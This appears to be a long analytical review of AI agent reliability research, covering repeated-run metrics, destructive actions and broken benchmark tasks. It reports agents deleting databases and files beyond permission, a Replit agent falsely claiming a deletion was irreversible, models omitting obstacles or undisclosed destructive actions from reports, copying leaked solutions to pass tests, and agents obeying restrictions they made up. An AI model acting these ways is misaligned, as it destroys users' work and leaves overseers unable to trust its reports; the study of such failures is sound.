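A robot that stands still might be stuck, or its model might still be computing the next action. In *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna controlled a simulated arm by calling tools and received a new observation after every movement. It succeeded in 56 of 400 runs. Of the 344 failures, 215 ran out of time, 66 ended when the agent asked a person for help when nobody was there to answer, and 35 reached the turn limit.

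Successful runs took about 31 turns and 17 minutes on average, and failed ones about 46 turns and 31 minutes. Turns averaged 34 to 41 seconds, including the time for the model, the vision tools and the simulator. Some of the 215 runs may have been stuck, while others may have needed only a few more turns. Chen and colleagues rightly warn that how a run ended doesn't establish why it failed. Limiting turns instead of minutes would at least remove the effect of slow replies.

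The results from Shaji and colleagues show how a time limit can count a slow but successful model as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 took between 30 and 150 seconds per reply but completed all 34 of its runs, the best record of the four models. Putting three objects away takes roughly a dozen actions, not counting looking or planning, so at 150 seconds per reply those runs would have timed out under a half-hour limit.

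Extra care can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues gave the agent a written guide drawn from an earlier successful run of the same task. The agent succeeded in 1 of 30 runs with the guide and 4 of 30 without it, a difference that could be chance. With the guide, it also used more turns and timed out more often. Most of the lessons they tried added another check or recovery step without improving the agent's perception or control.

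A stronger model helped. In a simpler harness with only three tools, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 21 of 130 tasks on the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Terra 58 and GPT-5.6 Sol 92. Sol closed the gripper on empty air less often than the other two and more often checked a preview of the gripper's position before moving. Changing only the language model can therefore make physical errors rarer, but it is unknown how much of the gain comes from model size.

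Among these studies, only the Qwen3.5 runs include loop counts for several sizes of one model family. They are good evidence that looping can fall sharply between 9 and 27 billion parameters when thinking is off. They don't show whether the remaining loops would disappear in a larger model, and they don't cover the slips that make physical tasks unrecoverable.

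## Repeated runs and successive model releases

In most of the labelled runs, each agent attempted each task once. A single attempt can't show whether an agent always fails a task or only sometimes does. The difference matters because running the agent again can fix an occasional failure, but a consistent one will remain until someone changes the model, the harness or the task.

### Two scores for repeated runs

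Suppose that an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task in each run, and that someone runs it $k$ times from the same starting point. Researchers use two scores. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Take one invented agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another that has a 60% chance on every task:

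| Agent | Average of single runs | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has the same chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

A programmer whose tests can recognise a correct repair can run the second agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the score to look at. An airline can't do this with refunds, because each customer's request gets one run, and pass^5 is closer to what the airline needs. (pass@k also assumes that every run starts afresh. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database in the first run, a second run can't succeed.)

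### Fifteen models on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of repeated runs. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used 26 τ-bench tasks after dropping 24 that contained errors.

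Their protocol calls for five runs per task, at temperature 0 where the model allows it. The results still vary because numerical rounding depends on factors such as server load and can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

To measure *outcome consistency*, they take each task's observed success rate $\hat{p}_t$ and average over the $T$ tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2.$$

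With five runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. According to the team's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so consistency scores from the preprint aren't comparable with the final ones.

The formula for outcome consistency gives a task the same score whether a model always fails it or always solves it. In Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the least accurate model solves 12.9% of the tasks and ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. When a model begins to solve tasks it always used to fail, its consistency will often drop before it rises.

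The same pattern appears when the 15 models are split into three groups by accuracy. These averages, calculated from the tracker, combine both benchmarks:

| | Five least accurate | Middle five | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Resistance to injected faults | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
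| Compliance with rules | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

*Calibration*, which measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, improved a lot. *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident in runs that succeed than in runs that fail, with 0.5 equal to chance. It improved little, and on GAIA some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A recent agent's stated confidence can therefore give a fair estimate of how often it fails but be little help in identifying which runs failed.

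Even weak models score close to the maximum on resistance to faults. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and malformed replies, which an agent can often get past by trying again. In *Hell or High Water*, by contrast, the disabled function stayed unavailable, and agents lost more than a third of their correct answers. The resistance score is also a ratio of success with faults to success without them, so a model that solves very little can still score 1.

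Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. (The companies don't publish sizes, so "smaller" presumably means cheaper versions such as Haiku and Flash.) They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. This has some support, since agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The dip in the middle column also suggests another explanation, that weak models are consistent because they keep failing.

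### Persistent failures fell faster than occasional ones

The tracker also has pages for single models on τ-bench. The percentages on Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of each task instead of the five in the protocol. With three runs, the consistency score reveals how many of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and the accuracy narrows down the rest:

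| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks solved every time (calculated) | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| Tasks with mixed results (calculated) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed every time (calculated) | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |
| Chance that repeating a failed run succeeds (calculated) | 11% | 19% | 31% |
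| Runs that broke a rule (calculated) | 64% | 5% | 6% |

Consistency rose by only 0.07 between the weakest and the strongest of these models, as the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five. With so few tasks, that drop could easily be chance. The number of tasks that the agent failed every time fell much further, from at least 16 to at most 3, so most of the improvement came from fewer persistent failures.

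The same numbers look better for the newer models if one counts only the tasks each model solved at least once. Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 30% of those tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 solved nearly 80%. An airline would care about this improvement, but it is mostly not visible in the consistency score.

A judge model, GPT-4o, produced the rule-breaking figures by looking for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the 15 models. The rate fell more than tenfold between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, then stayed about level, with violations in four of 78 runs for GPT-5.2 and five of 78 for GPT-5.5.

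The violations that remained were hardly milder. With low-severity violations scored as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, the average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.63 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. However, the two GPT averages are based on only a handful of runs, so they show little about the trend.

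### Is reliability on a plateau?

Reliability lags behind accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues say, but it still improves across the models they tested, even though they describe it in one caption as "an industry-wide plateau". Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (which combines calibration and discrimination). It rises from 0.73 for the five least accurate models to 0.85 for the five most accurate, closing 44% of the gap to a perfect score. The failure rate falls by about two thirds over the same range.

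The average also combines measures that changed very differently. Robustness started so high that it could barely rise. Predictability rose steeply, while consistency hardly changed until the most accurate group. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because they didn't want good average behaviour to hide rare serious harm. The average therefore also omits compliance with rules, which was among the biggest improvements.

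The latest releases look more like a plateau on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable there than the models they replaced, although they solved more tasks. This finding covers only a few releases on one benchmark in one harness. The plateau may also end, because inconsistency has to disappear if failures do. A task's shortfall in consistency is $4p(1-p)$, which can't exceed four times its failure rate. A model that fails 5% of the time must score at least 0.80 for consistency, and one that fails 1% of the time at least 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from that point.

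### The same mistake or a different one

An agent that fails a task ten times may make one mistake ten times or ten different mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into these two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its average answer is right but individual answers vary around it.

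"The Hot Mess of AI" examines how very capable systems will fail. A system with high bias would consistently pursue the wrong goal, while one with high variance would fail unpredictably, in ways more like industrial accidents. The study used at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Most of the tasks were exam questions, but some were software repairs from SWE-bench.

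The clearest result is that errors were more incoherent on questions that made models reason longer. This held even within a single task. When Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each software repair task at the median number of actions, the longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although the two groups scored similarly.

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. Researchers grouped questions from the MMLU exam by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors became less incoherent with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate each step of a procedure for finding the lowest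 point of a bowl-shaped curve. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while erratic errors become rarer. Suppose that an agent passes a particular software test with probability $p$. On the squared-error measure that Hägele and colleagues use for SWE-bench, its error splits into

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and error-incoherence, the last term divided by the total, is simply $p$. An agent that passes the test 30% of the time has an incoherence of 30%. If its successor passes 90% of the time, incoherence rises to 90%, even though variance has fallen from 0.21 to 0.09. Over many tests, the measure equals the chance that repeating a failed attempt succeeds. The τ-bench table contains the same quantity for whole tasks, where it rose from 11% to 31% as the models improved.

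So a rise in incoherence on hard tasks may partly mean that a larger model has begun to solve tasks that a smaller one never solved. The fall on easy tasks may occur because, once a model has stopped making careless slips, its remaining errors are on questions it always gets wrong, including any with a wrong answer key. This algebra doesn't apply exactly to the exam questions, where the main measure compares probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues got similar results with squared error.

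The software measure also misses some of what the word "incoherent" suggests. If an agent writes ten different bad patches that all fail the same tests, the ten runs count as pure bias.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate what causes incoherence and that they can measure bias only where a right answer exists, which excludes most open-ended goals. They also expect a different outcome if training rewards the wrong objective. A larger model would then learn that objective more exactly, and the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrank. They believe their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their results can't rule out the problem elsewhere.

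Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts but doesn't change bias. In an experiment with o4-mini, the results of averaging up to 32 answers followed this rule. Agents can rarely use this method directly, because actions such as refunds can't be averaged and some actions can't be undone before another attempt. Larger thinking budgets also made errors slightly less incoherent, except with Sonnet 4.

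### Does a persistent failure belong to the model or the task?

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated much longer runs. It uses eight simulated lives, in each of which an assistant looks after someone's insurance, housing, work and family matters for 60 days. Each life contains 24 problems that the agent must notice and resolve before a deadline, such as an insurer recording a paid premium as unpaid. Each of six systems went through every life three times, giving 3,456 results. Success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok to 61.6% for OpenAI's Astra.

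Of all the failures, 64.8% came from targets that the same system failed in all three runs. Five systems shared a harness, and Astra used OpenAI's Codex. The published counts allow a comparison, with rates over all results:

| | Five systems, shared harness | Astra, Codex harness |
|---|---|---|
| All failures (calculated) | 65% | 38% |
| On targets that the system failed all three times (calculated) | 44% | 15% |
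| On targets that it solved once or twice (calculated) | 21% | 24% |

As on τ-bench, the stronger system has far fewer persistent failures and about as many occasional ones. Some of the difference may come from the harness. Three runs are too few to prove that a failure is permanent. A system with a 20% chance of resolving a target will fail it three times in a row about half the time, so the true share of permanent failures is below 64.8%.

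Most of the persistent failures depended on the system as well as the task. Among the five systems with the shared harness, there were 425 cases in which a system failed a target on every attempt. In 305 of these (72%), another of the five resolved the target at least once. The other 120 cases came from 24 targets that all five systems failed in all 15 attempts. Since the harness was the same, the differences in the 305 cases must come from the models, apart from some luck in so few runs.

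Two systems with nearly the same score could fail on different targets. Fable resolved 208 of 576 targets and Qwen resolved 206, but 150 targets were resolved by only one of them, 76 by Fable and 74 by Qwen. Repeated runs of one system would also differ on some targets, so 150 overstates the difference between the two systems. Among the failures that Zhang and colleagues classified, Fable more often lacked information it needed (46% against 25%), and Qwen more often obeyed a restriction it had made up (30% against 23%).

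An agent that misreads a message can record a restriction that doesn't exist and stay stuck because of it. One agent received a rejection and saved a note that it had to wait for another record. The rejection contained no such requirement, but the agent was still waiting days later. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a note that wrongly forbade contact with someone. When they corrected the note, the agents resumed enquiries that the rules allowed. For failures like these, fixing the agent's memory may be quicker than waiting for a larger model.

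Toloka, a company that sells evaluations, reached a different conclusion about which models share these failures. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, de la Gueronniere (2026) describes more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 of Toloka's private business tasks. The best model reliably finished about half, and de la Gueronniere calls the remaining failures stable and "shared across the frontier". The conclusions may differ because the tasks were of different kinds. But a faulty task or answer key would also make every model fail repeatedly, and outsiders can't check for this because the tasks are private.

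Comparing models on the same task in the same harness is a rough test for failures that persist as models grow. If one model always fails and another succeeds, the task is possible and the failure isn't a limit on models in general. Making the first model larger still might not help, because the second may have succeeded because it was trained differently. If every model always fails, the task may be broken or lack necessary information, or the models may share a weakness, and more runs won't distinguish these causes.

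### A failure that rose in a newer release

Most failures in these comparisons became rarer in stronger models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports an exception. In two tests, the two new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

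Improper actions had already declined in the previous release. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive steps, such as unauthorised transactions. So one kind of failure kept falling while another rose, and a score that combined the two might have shown no change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", which suggests intent. But an agent could also leave an obstacle out of its report because it judged the detail unimportant or lost track of it. As with false reports of success, training could also be a cause if the checker that assigns rewards accepts a report that doesn't mention the missing file. Greater opportunity explained several of the earlier rises, but it would explain this one only if the new models ran into the obstacles more often.

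Whatever causes the omissions, OpenAI substantially reduced them by adding instructions to Codex, its programming harness, so the same models can report obstacles when told to. But someone who moves to the new models in a harness without those instructions could get an agent that does less damage and also gives less warning when its work is incomplete. The omissions aren't direct evidence about the effect of model size.

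## Irreversible actions in tests and in use

Most failures waste the user's time or produce a result that somebody has to redo. A few permanently destroy something. OpenAI and Anthropic both test how often their models cause such damage, so these failures can be tracked across releases.

### Whether anyone can undo it

An agent's error is unrecoverable if it can't be undone, as when the agent deletes a company's customer database and nobody kept a backup. If the agent overwrites a file and git has the earlier version, the error is recoverable even if the agent never runs the single command that would restore it.

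Git can restore only what somebody has committed, so the same folder can contain both recoverable and unrecoverable work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists commands that an agent might run after a request as simple as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch". One of them, `git reset --hard`, returns files to their last committed version, which destroys any edits made since but does no lasting harm to committed work. Another, `git clean -xfd`, deletes files that git has never recorded. A count of these commands would therefore mix permanent losses with harmless resets.

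### One test across eight models

OpenAI noticed that its Codex programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the run. It added a simulated user to their reinforcement learning who changed files while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone. OpenAI then built a test of the same behaviour. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are presumably the fraction of runs in which the user's work survived.

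Results for GPT-5.2-Codex and later models also include a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run without touching the user's changes.

| Model | Main test | Long runs: user's work preserved | Long runs: own changes perfectly undone | Training or prompting described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | | Earlier model, for comparison |
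| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 | The same, plus cautious prompting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 | Training to undo its own changes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 | Training to undo its own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | | | Training without the cautious prompting |

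Failures on the main test fell from 34% with GPT-5-Codex to 10% with GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the score hardly changed between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, although both models had trained with the simulated user. The largest improvement came with the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, OpenAI had also added instructions to the harness that told the model to ask the user about conflicting edits, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Those instructions may have contributed as much to the improvement as the model did.

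The same model did worse than its predecessor on the long runs, preserving the user's work only 8% of the time. Leaving a user's edits alone while writing code is apparently a different skill from separating them from one's own edits at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training aimed at the second skill, after which the score rose to 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got much better at undoing its own changes but still preserved the user's work in only 57% of the long runs.

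Users should not expect these rates in ordinary use, because the test plants conflicting edits on purpose and most ordinary runs contain none. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the rise to 88% but pointed out that the remaining 12% means nobody can fully relax, which is fair as a warning. The cards also don't give the number of runs, so a difference of two points could be chance.

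Progress then stopped or reversed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped the cautious prompting and tried to train the same caution into the model while making it more independent. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.83 for the new flagship, Sol, compared with 0.88 for a recent version of GPT-5.5. Both models completed the task without overwriting anything in 44% of runs.

### Size or training?

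GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, with Sol the largest and Luna apparently the smallest. OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts, but these models provide the closest available match to a same-family comparison for destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds results for the same models in simulated workplace applications, such as email and project management, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files can lead to mistakes.

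| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test: overwrote the user's work (calculated) | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| Coding test: solved the task without overwriting | 32% | 37% | 44% |
| Workplace test: destructive action | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Workplace test: destructive action, with a confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the coding test, the largest model destroyed work about a third less often than the smallest. In the workplace test, size made no visible difference. Larger models may have been less likely to take an irreversible action at each opportunity but had more opportunities to do so. The card doesn't report the rate per opportunity, which would show whether this happened.

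Changing the instructions reduced these mistakes more than changing the model did. The default confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, brought all three models to 0.0%. GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, reached 0.0% even without the policy, after training that taught it to be careful with consequential actions. Astra may also be larger than Sol, but Luna reached 0.0% with the policy, so avoiding these mistakes doesn't require a larger model.

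A failure with a score of 0.0% may still occur, and the highest rate consistent with that score depends on the number of runs, which the card doesn't report. For example, Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it. The policy probably didn't cause any disruption, so the 0.0% was more likely luck.

Failure rates fell even more steeply in Anthropic's test of destructive actions in production (systems in live use), from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. A separate audit found several cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview took destructive actions without disclosing them, and none in the final version. Versions of one model usually have the same number of parameters, so this difference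 suggests that training mattered. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

The two companies' tests differ too much to compare their scores. Within each company, though, most of the changes with a known cause came from training or instructions aimed at the problem. Training and instructions can also make the problem worse, as they may have done with Sol.

OpenAI saw a similar rise and fall when it simulated how its models would behave on employees' real programming tasks. A monitoring model looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 had, which OpenAI suspects was partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest thinking settings. The rate then fell with Astra, which had 34 flags in 54,218 tasks against 73 for Sol, a difference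 too large to be chance. Astra reasoned about whether it was being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out every task where either model did so made the gap slightly larger, but this check would miss cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

These flags also cover evading security controls and leaking files, so they aren't a count of destroyed data. All four examples OpenAI published for Astra concern access or permissions, not deletion.

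### When a flagged action turns out to be harmless

Counting destructive actions requires a rule for recognising them, and the obvious rules flag too many actions. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent that tries several routes through a website and goes back when one fails. Going back is safe only if nothing permanent has changed, so the harness checks for permanent changes before and after an action.

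Before the action, the harness flags button clicks and Enter key presses, unless the button has a label such as "search" or "back". Afterwards, it checks the requests the browser sent to the website. A GET request normally just fetches a page, whereas POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change stored data. If the harness finds one of those, it discards its earlier positions on the site and continues from the current page.

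The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. Counting the advance flags would therefore overstate the number of lasting changes by a factor of about 2.7. If a harness asked the user to approve every flagged action, nearly two in three requests would be needless, and users who get many of these may stop reading them. The 37% figure doesn't measure how many changes the first check missed. That check treats links as safe, for example, but on some sites a link can delete a record.

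Even a confirmed destructive action may be harmless. Dihan and colleagues call any change to stored data destructive, which would include posting a comment that the user asked for. Suppose an agent's runs contain 1,000 flagged actions, of which 370 change stored data. Of those changes, 37 are unwanted, and 10 of the unwanted ones can't be undone. The share of flagged actions that change stored data, 37%, comes from the study, and the other figures are illustrative. A report could give any of these four counts as the number of destructive actions.

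The choice of what to count matters most when the count is meant to show a trend. A stronger agent completes more tasks that involve posting or editing, so it will make more lasting changes even if it never damages anything. The count of unwanted edits in *WorldBench* avoids this problem, but it still includes edits that someone could undo if the application keeps earlier versions.

### Losses in real use

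In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database during a freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but he tried Replit's rollback and it worked.

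So the error in the best-known case of an agent destroying a database was, strictly, recoverable. It could easily have become unrecoverable in practice if Lemkin had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects users whatever model runs the agent.

OpenAI has reported that one of its employees authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Git refuses to remove a working copy with uncommitted changes unless the command overrides this check. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost.

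Outside users reported worse incidents after the model's release in July 2026. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several of their accounts. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database when Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked.

In every case that Vaughan found, the user had given Codex full access and turned off its *sandbox*, which by default keeps the agent's edits inside the project folder and blocks the network. The sandbox would probably have prevented these losses, because the agent couldn't have reached the rest of the computer or a remote database. It wouldn't prevent the loss of uncommitted work inside the project folder, which is what OpenAI's coding test measures.

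*OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, a brief news summary, reports that OpenAI responded by changing both the harness and the model. The company told Codex not to reuse the computer's environment variables, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands and added safety training. Environment variables are named settings, one of which holds the location of the user's home folder. If an agent reuses that variable for a temporary folder and the change doesn't take effect, a command meant to clear the temporary folder could delete the user's files instead.

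### More incidents at a lower rate

One well-documented incident is enough to establish that a failure still occurs, and often how. The Sol cases show that agents had not stopped destroying data by mid-2026. But incident reports can't tell us how often this happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs took place, and most incidents never become public. An incident is more likely to become known if the user has many followers or can't quickly restore the files.

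The number of public reports is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = N \times r \times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $r$ the rate of incidents per run and $q$ the fraction of incidents that somebody reports publicly. Suppose that the rate falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, and that public interest doubles the chance of a report (all the figures are invented):

| | Earlier | Later |
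|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Fraction reported | 5% | 10% |
| Public reports | 5 | 20 |

Incidents double and reports quadruple, although each run has become ten times safer. Someone who judged the agents by the news would conclude that they were getting worse. News coverage can also make agents seem to improve when they haven't, because reports can dwindle when the public loses interest in a failure that is as common as before.

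The total number of incidents falls only if the rate per task falls faster than the number of tasks grows. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags per task as Sol. If the same rates held in use, Astra would produce more flagged actions in total than Sol once people gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks.

The damage per incident can also change. According to *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far but also probably its riskiest, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. An agent that can administer a company's servers can destroy more data with one command than an agent confined to a single folder. Backups limit that loss even when nobody knows how often such incidents happen.

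## Audits of the tasks that agents still fail

Some benchmark tasks have faulty instructions, tests or environments, so even a perfect agent would fail them. These failures don't decline as models grow, so anyone who counts them as agent errors may mistake them for a persistent weakness in the models. Auditors have found many such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and τ-bench, three of the benchmarks researchers use most often to study how agents fail.

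### Tasks that a correct answer can't pass

In software tasks, the usual fault is a requirement that appears in the tests but not in the instructions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about the Python tool pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the instructions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another task, the instructions describe one bug but the tests check repairs for three. Tests can also contradict the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two.

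Answer keys can be wrong too. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found nine whose answer key conflicts with the airline's written policy, mostly over cancellations and compensation certificates. An agent can therefore fail these tasks by following the policy.

Shi and colleagues found similar faults while building Harbor-Index, a set of hard tasks taken from many benchmarks. In CRustBench, where the agent translates C programs into Rust, the tests accept only one fixed interface, so they reject a correct translation whose function signatures differ. A SWE-bench Pro task required particular log messages and page identifiers that the instructions didn't specify. In four GAIA2 tasks, the simulated events that the checker was waiting for never happened, so every run timed out whatever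 the agent did. (The GAIA2 fault was in the Harbor team's own conversion of the tasks, and the team later fixed it.)

These task faults look like different failure modes. A GAIA2 run that waits for an event that never comes looks like a dead end, and a correct repair that misses a hidden requirement looks like a wrong patch. Broken tasks can therefore keep the rate of one failure mode high while the rates of others fall.

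### Tasks that agents pass without solving

Some tasks have the opposite fault and hide real failures by passing agents that did not solve them. *Harbor-Index*, the Terminal-Bench post that announced the set, reports that FeatureBench, a test of adding features to software, left a copy of the reference solution where the agent could read it. Stronger models copied it instead of writing the feature. One CRustBench task passed any agent that typed in the expected value, because the checker never confirmed that the program had computed it.

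Models can also remember answers from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks.

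If larger models remember more answers or find more loopholes, their failure rates will fall faster than their skill improves. This can hide real weaknesses that persist as models grow. Broken tasks can also mislead, because models may keep failing them even after gaining the skills the tasks were meant to test.

### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose that 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are broken and that every agent fails them. A perfect agent then fails 5% of the tasks. An agent that fails 8% has failed 40 tasks, of which 25 were broken, so it really fails 15 of the 475 sound tasks, or 3.2%. In general, if $F$ is the measured failure rate and $b$ the fraction of tasks that are broken, the failure rate on sound tasks is

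$$r = \frac{F-b}{1-b}.$$

The correction matters more as agents improve, as these invented results show:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks, out of 500 | 100 (20%) | 40 (8%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Failed sound tasks, out of 475 | 75 (15.8%) | 15 (3.2%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Broken tasks, share of failures | 25% | 63% | 89% |

Between the medium and large models, the failure rate drops by 80% on the sound tasks, but the measured rate across all tasks drops by only 30%, which looks like the start of a plateau. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, allow for mislabelled questions by fitting a curve whose maximum accuracy is below 100%.

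The formula overcorrects if agents pass some of the broken tasks. If the medium model passed five of them from memory, 20 of its 40 failures were real, and its true failure rate is 4.2%.

### Half of the airline tasks, a sixth of the repairs

OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those examined and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In 49 of the 82, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 26 they checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

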